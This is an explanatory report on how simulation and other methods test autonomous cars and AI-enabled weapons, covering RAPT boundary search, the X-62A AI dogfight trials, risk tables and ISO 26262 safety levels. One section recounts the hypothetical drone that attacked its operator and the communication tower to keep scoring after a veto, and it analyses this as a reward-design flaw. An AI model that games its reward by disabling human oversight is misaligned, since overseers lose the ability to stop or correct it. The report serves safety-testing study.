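The guidebook describes three ways of choosing scenarios. The first is automatic domain randomisation, a technique from machine-learning training. A program varies features of the environment, such as light, weather and terrain, and of the machine, such as sensor noise. Small variations help catch software that has learned a quirk of the simulator. For example, a target detector might recognise simulated tanks only because they are all the same shade of green, and changing the shade slightly would reveal the problem.

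The ranges that testers choose limit what the method can find. If testers vary the power of an enemy jammer from 0 to 100 watts and the real one produces 1,000, the simulation won't show what happens at 1,000 watts, no matter how many times they run it. The Department of Defense notes that setting realistic ranges takes expertise, and for enemy equipment even the experts may be guessing.

Failure-path testing instead exposes the system to conditions it should never face, such as invalid input, a broken network connection or a computer that has run out of memory, and checks whether it recovers or at least fails safely. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes how six piloted F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific in February 2007 lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications when they reached the international date line. Their software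 apparently could not handle the sudden change of date. The aircraft got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. A simulation that ran the same software and moved its clock by a day might have revealed the fault before the flight.

### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The third method, boundary testing, looks for conditions in which a small change makes a large difference to the outcome. One tool the Department of Defense suggests for this is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed it to help military test ranges choose the most informative live tests, because they can run only a few for each system.

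*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates RAPT on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle has to cross an area two kilometres wide, reach a goal and return to a recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres across, may stand in its way. The vehicle turns back early if it estimates it can't complete the trip on its remaining charge. Each run gets two scores, one for reaching the goal and one for returning safely.

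The east and north positions of the three obstacles make six parameters. Ten values for each would give a million scenarios, and a simulated mission can last for hours, so RAPT searches in steps:

1. It runs some scenarios and fits a statistical model to the scores. The model predicts the score for obstacle positions that nobody has tested, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
2. It picks a new scenario where the model predicts a steep change in the score and is still uncertain. If RAPT looked only for steep changes, it would keep retesting boundaries it had already found. If it looked only for uncertainty, it would end up spreading its tests evenly.
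3. It runs the new scenario, updates the model and repeats.
4. At the end, it groups runs with the same outcome and looks for close neighbours with different outcomes. These pairs mark the boundaries, and engineers can use them to plan live tests.

A very small change to a simulated scenario can change the outcome. In an example from *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019), moving one obstacle's coordinate from 0.80 to 0.79 changed the outcome from a collision to a decision to turn back. Such a pair of runs is useful to engineers because only one thing differs between them.

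Mullins and colleagues measured how well RAPT's search works by running it on mathematical functions with known boundaries. On a function with two inputs and sharp edges, RAPT found nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half as many tests as a method that spaced its tests evenly. With a third input, RAPT still did better than even spacing but needed many more tests. A real weapon has far more than three inputs, so its testers can't expect to map every boundary.

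The underwater example is weaker evidence about real vehicles. The researchers gave the vehicle simple software so that there would be boundaries to find. The first version of RAPT also assumed that a scenario always has the same outcome, which is rarely true at sea.

The 2019 study dealt with this by adding changing currents and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. The researchers generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one ten times. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on the first run, stayed safe but failed its mission on the second, and completed its mission but broke a safety rule on the third. The cause was a real weakness in the software, which treated the position estimate as exact when planning a route. Even with a small position error, the vehicle could cut through a forbidden area that its sonar couldn't detect.

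With this kind of randomness, a boundary becomes a band in which the vehicle sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate there, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points if the true rate is 50%. Mullins and colleagues also found that RAPT's advantage shrank as the band widened. Once the band covered the whole search space, RAPT spread its tests about as evenly as an ordinary method.

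The thesis *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* reports that naval test facilities have used the tool to find conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour in underwater vehicles, and that the team turned simulated cases into field tests with real hardware at the Navy's site in Keyport, Washington. The underwater examples contain only obstacles, currents and forbidden areas, with no opponent trying to defeat the vehicle, even though the tool's name includes the word "adversarial".

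### Simulated enemies and swarms

To test weapons against opponents that fight back, the Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces, some controlled by AI, probe a system for weaknesses. The simplest simulated enemy follows a script based on intelligence about real tactics. Its behavior is easy to understand but limited to what the scriptwriters thought of. A learning opponent can discover new tactics by playing against the weapon thousands of times, much as the tester in adaptive stress testing learns to cause crashes.

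Searching for likely failures makes less sense for weapons than for cars, because an enemy will choose a tactic that works even if it is unusual. The tester still has to limit what the simulated enemy can do. Otherwise, a simulated missile might win by turning more tightly than any real missile could, or by exploiting an error in the simulator's radar model. The Department of Defense acknowledges that assumptions about what an enemy can do may not match real threats. When a weapon loses to a simulated enemy, engineers can examine the tactic and judge whether it is realistic, but a win shows only that the weapon can beat that particular enemy.

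A swarm can act in far more ways than a single vehicle. If ten boats each choose one of five moves at ten moments, they can act in about $10^{70}$ different ways. Testing one boat thoroughly doesn't show how ten will behave together, because two boats that each avoid collisions correctly may still block each other's escape.

Some swarm research has included tests on the water. *Swarms of Pirates* (2024) describes autonomous boats that play the attackers in red-team exercises, and compares field tests from 2019 with the researchers' simulations and calculations. Testing a defensive system against physical boats avoids some of the errors of a simulated opponent, but people still have to decide how the attackers should behave.

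Drewes (2025), an executive at the defence contractor SAIC, describes underwater vehicles that work as a team to detect and track hostile ones. The developers used simulation and machine learning to create the team's behaviour, then deployed it on real vehicles. This is evidence that simulation can shorten development, but it comes from a company that sells such work. Neither project tested whether a swarm would attack the wrong target.

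### The X-62A: from simulated dogfights to real ones

The best-known public case of moving combat software from a simulator to a real machine is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a flying test bed. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the project as part of its Air Combat Evolution programme. AI agents first fought dogfights between simulated F-16s. Less than three years later, in December 2022, developers loaded the agents' software into the X-62A and it flew the aircraft, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

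The programme made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a live aircraft (DefenseScoop, 2024). Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, calls this the first dogfight at visual range between an AI and a human pilot. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights.

The team could change its AI agents quickly because the aircraft has a separate safety system. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said the team could update the agents with data from one flight and fly them again within hours. The official also called it critical to fly agents trained in simulation to check how the real flights differed from the simulated ones. This is an example of the guidebook's feedback loop, with a fighter as the surrogate.

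The programme is strong evidence that AI trained in a simulator can control a real fighter during combat manoeuvres, but much weaker evidence about how well the simulator predicted the results. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), officials declined to say how often the AI beat the human pilot and said the purpose was to demonstrate safe testing. Without the win rate, outsiders can't compare the real dogfights with the simulated ones. The frequent software changes would make this difficult anyway, since the last flight tested a rather different system from the first.

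In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an AI-controlled fighter jet as it pursued a piloted jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). His ride showed the Air Force's confidence in the aircraft, but one more flight added little to the evidence.

*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports more recent tests in which AI agents carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights, using data from the aircraft's own infrared sensor pod. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). Even if no attempt failed, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%, with 95% confidence. That limit would apply to similar intercepts, not to those in which an enemy releases flares to confuse the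 sensor. The AI's task was to steer the aircraft into position, which is easier to score than a decision about whether to fire.

There is only one X-62A, which limits the number of flights, so the Air Force and DARPA have converted a group of ordinary F-16s under the VENOM programme. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying one of them under human supervision. A larger fleet should produce more flight data to compare with simulations, though still far less than a taxi fleet produces.

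The British trial at Copehill Down, described in the first section, studied how soldiers would use their equipment, so it is not comparable evidence of how well simulated combat predicts real combat.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

The US Air Force never ran the simulated test in which an AI drone was said to have "killed" its operator. The Guardian reported the test on 1 June 2023, and news outlets around the world repeated the story. It came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He said the drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences, but a human operator could forbid an attack, so the drone killed the operator to keep scoring. According to Hamilton, after being told not to do that, it destroyed the tower that the operator used to communicate with it.

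Within a day, Wood recounts, an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, and Hamilton explained that he had been describing a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said, although he maintained that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves or how often AI weapons attack their operators, but it does describe a recognisable design error. The drone's scoring rule rewarded destroying targets and left out something its designers cared about even more. When they added one prohibition, the drone found another way to bypass the operator.

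A simulator could reveal this error only if it modelled the operator and the tower as objects that the drone could attack. If it treated the operator's veto as a message with no physical source, the drone could not attack the operator or the tower, and it would pass the test. The testers' scoring rule would also have to count an attack on the operator as a failure. If they copied the drone's rule and counted only destroyed air defences, the worst run might get the highest score. Someone has to think of such hazards before the test, and a later section describes STPA, a method for finding them.

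Wood argues that even if this result had been real, it would not have justified abandoning the drone, because testing is meant to find dangerous behaviour before a weapon enters service. If every bad result leads to calls for cancellation, he says, developers will learn to hide their failures. This is a good argument for tolerating failures in a simulator, provided that engineers fix them and test the weapon again. But the public then has to trust a process whose results it often can't see. Officials in the X-62A programme, for example, would not say how many dogfights the AI had won.

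## Which kinds of risk must testing cover?

To catch hazards like the imaginary drone's attack on its operator, a test team needs a list of what could go wrong. A full list has to draw on several sources, because standards for cars don't cover firing on friendly troops and guidance on weapons doesn't cover blocking an ambulance.

For vehicles, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) matches the causes of harm to the engineering standards that deal with them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out what a fully automated vehicle must handle to be approved in the EU. For weapons, the Department of Defense has the broadest list of technical risks. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 essay by scholars of law and philosophy, adds dangers that arise from war itself, such as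 escalation.

### From a cause to a harm

Nolte and colleagues describe harm as the end of a chain that starts with a cause, such as a software fault, that makes the car behave dangerously. Whether that behaviour hurts anyone depends on the context, such as someone crossing the street, and on whether that person can get out of the way.

The probability of harm depends on every link. Suppose a fault stops a car from braking once in 10,000 hours, someone is in its path 1% of the time, and half of those people can't get out of the way. The number of people hit per hour of driving is then

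$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The European Commission suggests a possible limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour from all causes together. If every collision were fatal, this one fault would cause five times that many.

Each number in the calculation needs its own method. Bench tests can show how often the part fails, recordings of traffic can show how often people are in the way, and simulation can show whether a collision follows. A team that only simulates must get the first two numbers from other sources.

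Some of the risks below are causes and others are harms, so they overlap. For example, a misread camera image is a cause that may lead a weapon to kill civilians, which is a harm. The overlap is useful because a team that misses a hazard when working forwards from causes may find it when working backwards from harms.

### Risks that vehicles and weapons share

| Risk | Example of a failure | What a simulator can test | What needs another method |
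|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A camera freezes and keeps sending its last image | Whether the software notices and responds safely | How often cameras freeze, from heat, vibration and wear tests |
| Inadequate design that works as intended | A car reacts as fast as its specification requires but can't stop in time on a wet road | Whether the design copes with a wide range of situations | Finding situations missing from the specification, from road data and expert review |
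| Perception or data error | A vision system treats anything of a certain red as a stop sign | Changes in colour, light, angle and weather | Real sensor recordings and checks of the training data |
| Conditions outside the design domain | A taxi designed for clear weather runs into fog | Whether it recognises the fog and stops safely | Track tests in real fog, which may be harder to recognise |
| Misuse, misplaced trust or failed handover | A driver is asleep when the car asks them to take over | What the car does when nobody responds | Long trials with ordinary users |
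| Cyberattack or deception | An attacker sends a drone a false position | What the drone does with the false position | Attempts by security experts to break into the real system |
| Interaction between systems | Two vehicles each wait for the other to go first | Large groups of machines running their real software | Joint trials with machines whose makers keep their software secret |
| Unsafe behaviour after a first failure | A car with weakened brakes plans its stop as if they were intact | Many combinations of a first failure and what follows | Track tests of a deliberately damaged vehicle |
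| Change introduced by an update | A new release brings back an old fault | Every test that earlier releases failed, plus a new sample | Gradual release and monitoring of the fleet |

The car industry has separate standards for component faults and inadequate designs. According to Nolte and colleagues, ISO 26262 covers failures of electrical and electronic parts, while ISO 21448 covers cars that are unsafe even when nothing has broken. The specification may be wrong, or the sensors and software may not be good enough for the conditions. Engineers test for faults by simulating a failure, and test the design by keeping everything working and varying the simulated situation.

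The Department of Defense gives an example of a bad specification for a robot arm that has to pick up a tool. The specification requires that the arm "shall not contact objects" and that it "shall grasp the tool", but no arm can do both. A simulation would expose the conflict if its scoring rule treated the tool as an object, but someone would still have to decide which requirement to change.

Regulators can also confuse the two kinds of risk. German rules require an automated car at an intersection to keep its time to collision above three seconds. A manufacturer that wants to allow less must evaluate whether that is safe, and the rules accept the standard for electronic failures as the benchmark for that evaluation. Nolte and colleagues object that leaving too small a gap is a design weakness rather than an electronic failure. Read literally, the rules might let a manufacturer comply by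 showing that its electronics are reliable, without showing that the smaller gap is safe.

The European Commission is clearer about this. Alongside malfunctions, it lists missed or false detections, disturbances such as fog and low sun, and foreseeable mistakes by passengers and other road users. It has separate requirements for cybersecurity, software updates, and what a vehicle does when it leaves its design domain, when a part fails and after a crash. Its rules therefore cover every risk in the table except interaction between automated systems. The best source on that risk is the Department of Defense guidebook, which warns that machines working together need a common understanding of their messages and goals, and that developers are so far writing standards only for simple tasks. Parts of a single machine can also interfere with each other. For example, an underwater vehicle's acoustic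 communications can disturb its sonar.

Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in tests of trust and handover. A volunteer in a half-hour simulator session expects something to go wrong and watches for it, but a commuter on their two-hundredth uneventful trip probably doesn't. The simulator can still test what the car does when the person fails to respond. China's new mandatory standard, published in July 2026, requires the car to bring itself to a safer state in that situation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

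Remote assistants help driverless taxis through difficult situations. In a letter asking US regulators to investigate, Senator Ed Markey (2026) wrote that companies' policies and required qualifications for these assistants vary widely. Testing the car alone leaves the assistants out, so a better test would put real assistants at their usual consoles, with the usual video delay, and assign several of them more than one car.

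A simulator can show how a drone responds to a cyberattack that feeds it a false position, but not how easily an attacker could carry out the attack. The Department of Defense says that human operators often notice absurd information, and that this check is lost without them. For example, a pilot over Texas would doubt an instrument that put the aircraft in the Atlantic, but an autonomous aircraft would detect the error only if someone had programmed it to compare the reading with other data.

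After a serious failure, a car can usually stop. The European Commission wants it to stop in the safest possible place, generally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from 50 km/h takes 24 metres, compared with 14 metres for the emergency stop in the example with the parked van. The gentler stop gives traffic behind more time to react but takes the car closer to whatever is ahead, so a test needs traffic both ahead of the car and behind it. An aircraft can't stop this way, so its designers have to choose between flying on, returning home and crashing somewhere empty.

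No single method covers all these risks. The UN's proposed global regulation for automated driving requires manufacturers to combine virtual tests, track tests and tests in real traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Risks particular to vehicles

| Risk | Example of a failure | What a simulator can test | What needs another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency scene | A car drives past flares and over a fire hose | Responses to lights, smoke, cones and common hand signals | Staged scenes with real crews, who improvise |
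| Obstruction of first responders | A confused car stops across the exit of a fire station | How long it delays an emergency vehicle | Drills in which crews practise moving the car |
| Fault repeated across a fleet | A power cut darkens the traffic lights and hundreds of cars stop at once | Many cars competing for a few remote assistants | Fleet monitoring and a rehearsed plan for clearing the roads |

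In July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), warned developers about driverless cars that enter emergency scenes, block ambulances and firefighters, or fail to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes "a clear pattern" over several months. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the main target of the warning was Waymo, which was running driverless cars in 11 US cities.

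In NHTSA's letter, Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the term that ISO 21448 uses for cars that are unsafe without any broken part. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". If a fleet drives four million miles a week and meets one emergency scene every 10,000 miles, a rate chosen here for illustration, it will meet 400 a week. A team that included only a handful of such scenes in its test set would have far too few.

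Tests that count only collisions can miss other kinds of harm. A car that blocks an ambulance for two minutes without hitting anything would pass such a test, and the delay would not appear in the company's crash rate either. The car may even have behaved as designed, since autonomous vehicles usually stop when their software cannot determine what to do. The simulator therefore has to include the ambulance and measure its delay.

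Some of the remedy lies outside the car, in guidance for emergency crews. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute has developed two guides for them, one on recognising automated vehicles and one on dealing with them. NHTSA is also considering a chapter on emergency responders in its voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A simulator can't show whether a firefighter will remember how to move a driverless taxi.

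Cars in a fleet share software, which creates a danger that one fault will affect many of them at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of stalling in a power cut. If the chances are independent, about ten cars stall each time, which a city can handle. But if the cause is a software defect that one power cut in 100 triggers, all 1,000 cars stall in that power cut and none stall in the other 99. Both cases average ten stalled cars per power cut, so testing one car at a time could give the same failure rate for both.

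The European Commission addresses shared faults indirectly, by requiring vehicles to record which software version was running during events such as collisions or system failures. Investigators can then find other cars with the same defect, but only after it has caused at least one such event.

### Risks particular to weapons

| Risk | Example of a failure | What a simulator can test | What needs another method |
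|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | A detector takes a tractor for a missile launcher | Angles, weather, damage and decoys | Images of real equipment and trials in the field |
| Harm to civilians | A weapon picks the right target as a bus drives past it | Movement of people, timing and blast | Evidence of where civilians are, and human review of the mission |
| Fire on friendly forces | A unit advances early and its identification signal fails | Lost signals and late position reports | Exercises with real units and radios but no live warheads |
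| Loss of communication or of the ability to abort | Jamming blocks an order to call off an attack | Delays, lost orders and false orders | Jamming of the real radio on a range |
| Unlawful use | A commander sends a weapon tested in open desert into a city | Whether the weapon obeys limits on area, time and type of target | Legal review, training and command procedures |
| Capture | An enemy recovers a drone and copies its target library | Whether it erases its data after losing contact | Attempts by engineers to extract data from the real hardware |
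| Unintended escalation | A patrol drone fires by mistake and the other side takes it for a planned attack | Chains of reactions under stated assumptions | War games with experienced officers and diplomats |

The Department of Defense lists American service members, allies and bystanders as possible victims of an unsafe autonomous weapon. Its guidebook also covers jammed and deceived datalinks, misbehaving systems that nobody can switch off, and the capture of systems, which could give away secret information or a technical advantage. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* covers civilian deaths, friendly fire, escalation and violations of the laws of war.

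A weapon can score well at recognising targets in tests and still seriously endanger civilians. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In a test with 500 tanks and 500 lorries, it flags 495 tanks and five lorries, so 99% of the vehicles it flags are tanks. In a district with ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it flags about ten of each, so about half of the vehicles it flags are civilian, even though its error rates are the same. To estimate the harm, testers need to know the mix of vehicles the weapon will encounter, which they cannot learn from a simulator.

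Testers also need to know how late a person can call off an attack. If the operator needs three seconds to decide and the order takes two seconds to get through, a drone flying at 200 km/h covers about 280 metres in the meantime, so the operator must notice any problem before the drone gets that close to its target. Designers have to decide what the drone does when the link fails. If it goes home, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio, but if it carries on, nobody can stop it from attacking a target that has become unlawful, such as a vehicle whose crew has surrendered.

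The essay argues that data from real conditions are preferable to simulated data when a weapon's risks are especially high. But nobody can stage the most important conditions, such as a battle in an inhabited town. The essay takes a partial solution from earlier work on military testing, which is to give weapons more freedom gradually, as hospitals do with newly qualified doctors. A drone might at first only search for radars, then recommend targets, and attack on its own only after its recommendations have proved reliable. This limits the harm from early mistakes, although a record from quiet patrols would still be weak evidence of how the drone would perform in a major war.

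### Why escalation and legal judgement resist a score

A simulator can score a collision because everyone agrees on what counts as one, but escalation is harder to score because it depends on how the other side interprets a shot. The same warning shot might calm one border incident and start a war in another. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points out that a weapon may cause escalation even when it works exactly as its designers intended, because an adversary can't tell whether a person meant it to act that way.

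The essay also warns that opposing AI systems could attack and counterattack faster than people can intervene. A simple model shows why this is hard to test. Suppose each side answers every attack with one that is $k$ times as large. After $n$ responses, the size of the latest attack is

$$A_n = A_0 k^n$$

where $A_0$ is the size of the first one. If $k$ is 0.8, the exchange shrinks to about 1% of its original size after 20 responses. If $k$ is 1.2, it grows 38-fold. At one response per second, either outcome takes 20 seconds. A simulator can do this arithmetic perfectly, but the result depends on how an enemy has programmed its weapons, which is secret, and on what its leaders would do next. Testers can't measure $k$ in peacetime, and a modest error in guessing it turns a pass into a catastrophe.

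Simulation can still show which assumptions lead to runaway exchanges and whether a limit on the weapon's own responses would stop them. For example, testers can easily check a rule that a drone may return fire only once before asking a person. This would show how the drone behaves under the rule, but it wouldn't give the probability of war.

Legal judgement is also hard to score because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and competent lawyers can disagree about the same case. A team could ask ten lawyers to judge 1,000 simulated attacks and score the weapon by how often it agrees with the majority. But a high score would show only that the weapon usually agrees with those lawyers, and the attacks it got wrong might be the worst ones.

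Other legal rules are much easier to test. A simulator can check whether a weapon stays out of a forbidden area or whether a car keeps to the speed limit. Under British law, an automated vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, so testers can estimate that risk as they would a crash rate. German law also imposes a general duty to drive with care and consideration, but Nolte and colleagues note that courts often have to settle how it applies, which leaves developers unsure what to build.

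Engineers can also test part of some ethical rules. The European Commission forbids a vehicle to weigh people by their personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. A team could run the same crash many times, changing only the age, sex or skin colour of the pedestrians, and check whether the car's choice changes. If it does, the cause may be a camera that detects some people later than others rather than a deliberate preference, so the team would also have to check the detections.

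The Department of Defense concedes that there are no established standards for testing its five ethical principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). It recommends domain randomisation, boundary testing and failure-path testing only for safety. For ethics, it suggests methods such as structured arguments backed by evidence, studies of how people work with the machine, and monitoring after the weapon enters service.

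Even for cars, regulators are relying less on fixed scores. The new UN rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Should testing cover law and ethics?

Engineering standards usually define harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Those who want to confine testing to this kind of harm have good reasons. Engineers can measure it, repeat the test and agree on the result, but they have no special authority to decide how many civilian deaths a military target is worth. If testing also covered lawfulness, a pass might mislead people into thinking every use of a weapon is lawful, when it can be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a crowded market.

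Vague requirements can themselves cause harm. Nolte and colleagues found that parts of the German rules demand that automated cars create no danger at all, while other parts accept some risk. Taken literally, the stricter passages would forbid any automated car from driving. Testing can't resolve such a contradiction, and adding undefined ethical terms could create more.

The main argument for a wider scope is that injury counts leave out things people reasonably care about. For example, a fleet that halved total road deaths while doubling deaths among wheelchair users would pass a test based on the total, but many people would call it unacceptable. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue that definitions based on net harm miss safety problems of automated vehicles, and they want the definition of risk to reflect what matters to the people affected.

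Nolte and colleagues also favour a wider view, but they think the existing definition of risk can accommodate it if harm includes violations of people's values, such as mobility or respect for the law. This makes trade-offs visible. A car that never leaves the garage injures nobody but provides no transport, so developers have to give up some safety for mobility. Nolte's team wants regulators to encourage developers to record their reasons for the trade-off. Most of the team are engineers, so the dispute doesn't simply divide engineers from lawyers.

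For weapons, the essay on just preparation for war follows the researchers Heather Roff and David Danks in distinguishing two kinds of trust. The first rests on predictability, such as a record of hitting the intended target. The second rests on confidence that the weapon will act in line with ethical principles in unforeseen situations. People develop this second kind with colleagues whose values they know, but it is much harder to develop with a machine. The essay argues that testing should support both kinds and compare the weapon with alternatives, including a human doing the same task, since a weapon that makes mistakes in 2% of cases may be better or worse than the soldiers it would replace.

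Testing that omits human judgement also omits part of the system. According to the essay, machines shape how people see a situation even when a person makes the final decision. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

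This worry is easy to test. Testers could give operators 100 recommended targets, ten of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject. If operators catch nine when they have two minutes per target but only two when they have ten seconds, their approval is a weak safeguard at the faster pace. The result bears directly on whether a person is really in control, and testers can get it without settling a question of ethics.

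The case for a narrow scope is therefore convincing about who should make legal and moral decisions, but much less convincing about what testers should measure. If testers exclude a subject because part of it is hard to score, they lose useful evidence about the rest.

In one of the Department of Defense's examples, commanders want to use an autonomous system in an upcoming operation because it could save lives. The system has already behaved in unintended ways several times, and nobody has tested it in some of the conditions the commanders expect. Testers can report how often it failed and which conditions remain untested, but they can't determine from those results whether using it would be right.

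## How does a risk analysis decide what to test?

A list of risks like the one in the last section doesn't tell a test team how to divide its time. For that, the team needs to estimate how much harm each situation contributes to the total, which is a sum over all scenarios:

$$R = \sum_i f_i\,p_i\,s_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the system meets scenario $i$, $p_i$ is the probability that it fails in that scenario, and $s_i$ is the average harm from a failure. Simulation mainly provides $p_i$. The other two have to come from traffic data, crash records or expert judgement.

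### From the sum to a number of runs

Nobody knows $p_i$ before testing, so the team can begin by ranking the scenarios by $f_i s_i$, the harm they would cause if the system failed every time. It then gives each scenario a share $B_i$ of the total risk it is willing to accept. The system passes if

$$p_i \le \frac{B_i}{f_i s_i}$$

By the rule of three, the team can show this with 95% confidence if the system completes about

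$$n_i = \frac{3 f_i s_i}{B_i}$$

runs without a failure. Suppose the team adopts the European Commission's possible limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour and gives each of four scenarios a tenth of it. With frequencies and severities invented for illustration, the results are:

| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Deaths per failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
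| Car ahead brakes hard | 0.2 | 0.002 | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Hidden cyclist crosses the car's path as it turns | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Child runs into the road at night | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Car hits a post while parking | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in 50 | 150 |

The cyclist scenario needs the most runs, although hard braking is more common and the child is more likely to die. 300,000 runs would take one computer 78 days, or a hundred computers less than a day, at the 22.5 seconds per run that Naziri and Stocco reported. If the car failed once, the team would need about 474,000 runs to support the same claim.

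The 300,000 runs must vary speed, light and other details in realistic proportions, unless the team corrects for the difference by importance sampling. An error in the other inputs also changes the number of runs needed by the same factor. If hidden cyclists are ten times as common as the team assumed, it needs three million runs.

The four scenarios account for only 40% of the limit. The remaining 60% has to cover everything else, including scenarios nobody has thought of. Leaving those out of the sum amounts to assuming they are harmless. Hazard-analysis methods help identify more scenarios, and some also rate them when good numbers aren't available.

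### ISO 26262: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic failures, replaces the numbers with classes. Analysts take a function such as braking, imagine a malfunction and combine it with a driving situation. They then rate how badly people could get hurt, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still prevent the injury. The exposure and controllability classes below follow Jama Software's *A Complete Guide to Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL)* (2023):

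| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Generally controllable |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival likely | Low probability | Most drivers could prevent injury |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
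| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone. The consultancy Kugler Maag stresses that this is different from how often the fault occurs. Analysts leave out the fault's frequency because they rate the risk before the design is finished, and the rating determines how hard engineers must work to prevent the fault.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. If none of the ratings is zero, analysts can get the same result by adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total needs only ordinary quality management.

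Adding the classes is a rough way of multiplying probabilities. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* infers from the standard's examples that raising the exposure or controllability class by one multiplies the risk by about ten. The ASIL is therefore a coarse version of one term in the risk sum, without the probability of the fault.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. They described 48 driving situations by features such as speed, type of road and the presence of pedestrians. They rated each hazard in these situations and gave it the worst resulting level. They noted that a potentially fatal hazard may still get a low level if the situation is rare or easy to control.

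### A car turning across a hidden cyclist

Suppose a driverless taxi turns left at 18 km/h across the oncoming lane, in a country that drives on the right. A lorry that has stopped to let it through hides a cyclist passing on the lorry's far side. The taxi's sensors first detect the cyclist when the taxi is six metres from the cyclist's path. The malfunction under study is a lost brake command.

The taxi could kill the cyclist, so the severity is S3. The analysts rate controllability C3 because the taxi has no driver and the cyclist has about a second to react. An alert driver with a foot over the brake might justify C2.

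Exposure is harder to rate, and the standard's examples support at least three answers. The taxi turns across traffic on almost every trip, which suggests E4 and ASIL D. It meets a hidden cyclist only once in 50 hours, but a taxi that works 16 hours a day would do so about every three days. The standard's examples put anything that happens at least monthly in E3, which gives ASIL C. Each encounter lasts only a few seconds, however, and situations that take up less than 1% of driving time belong in E2 or lower, which gives at most ASIL B. (Electronic Design attaches "less than 1%" to E1 and "1% to 10%" to E2, but with tenfold steps that would leave nothing for E4.)

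Whichever level they choose, the analysts then write a safety goal, such as "the taxi must stop for a crossing road user even if it loses a brake command". They also calculate the fault-tolerant time interval, the standard's term for how long the fault can last before it becomes dangerous. At 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second, the taxi needs 1.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it has to stop a metre short of the cyclist's path, it can travel another 3.2 metres before braking, which takes 0.64 seconds. The software normally needs 0.3 seconds to react, so a backup has about 0.34 seconds to notice the lost command and apply the brakes.

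The team tests this in a simulator that runs the taxi's real software, places the lorry and the cyclist, and deletes the brake command when the software issues it. The team varies the taxi's speed from 10 to 25 km/h, the distance at which the cyclist appears from 4 to 12 metres, and how long the command stays lost. The taxi passes if it stops at least a metre short of the cyclist's path.

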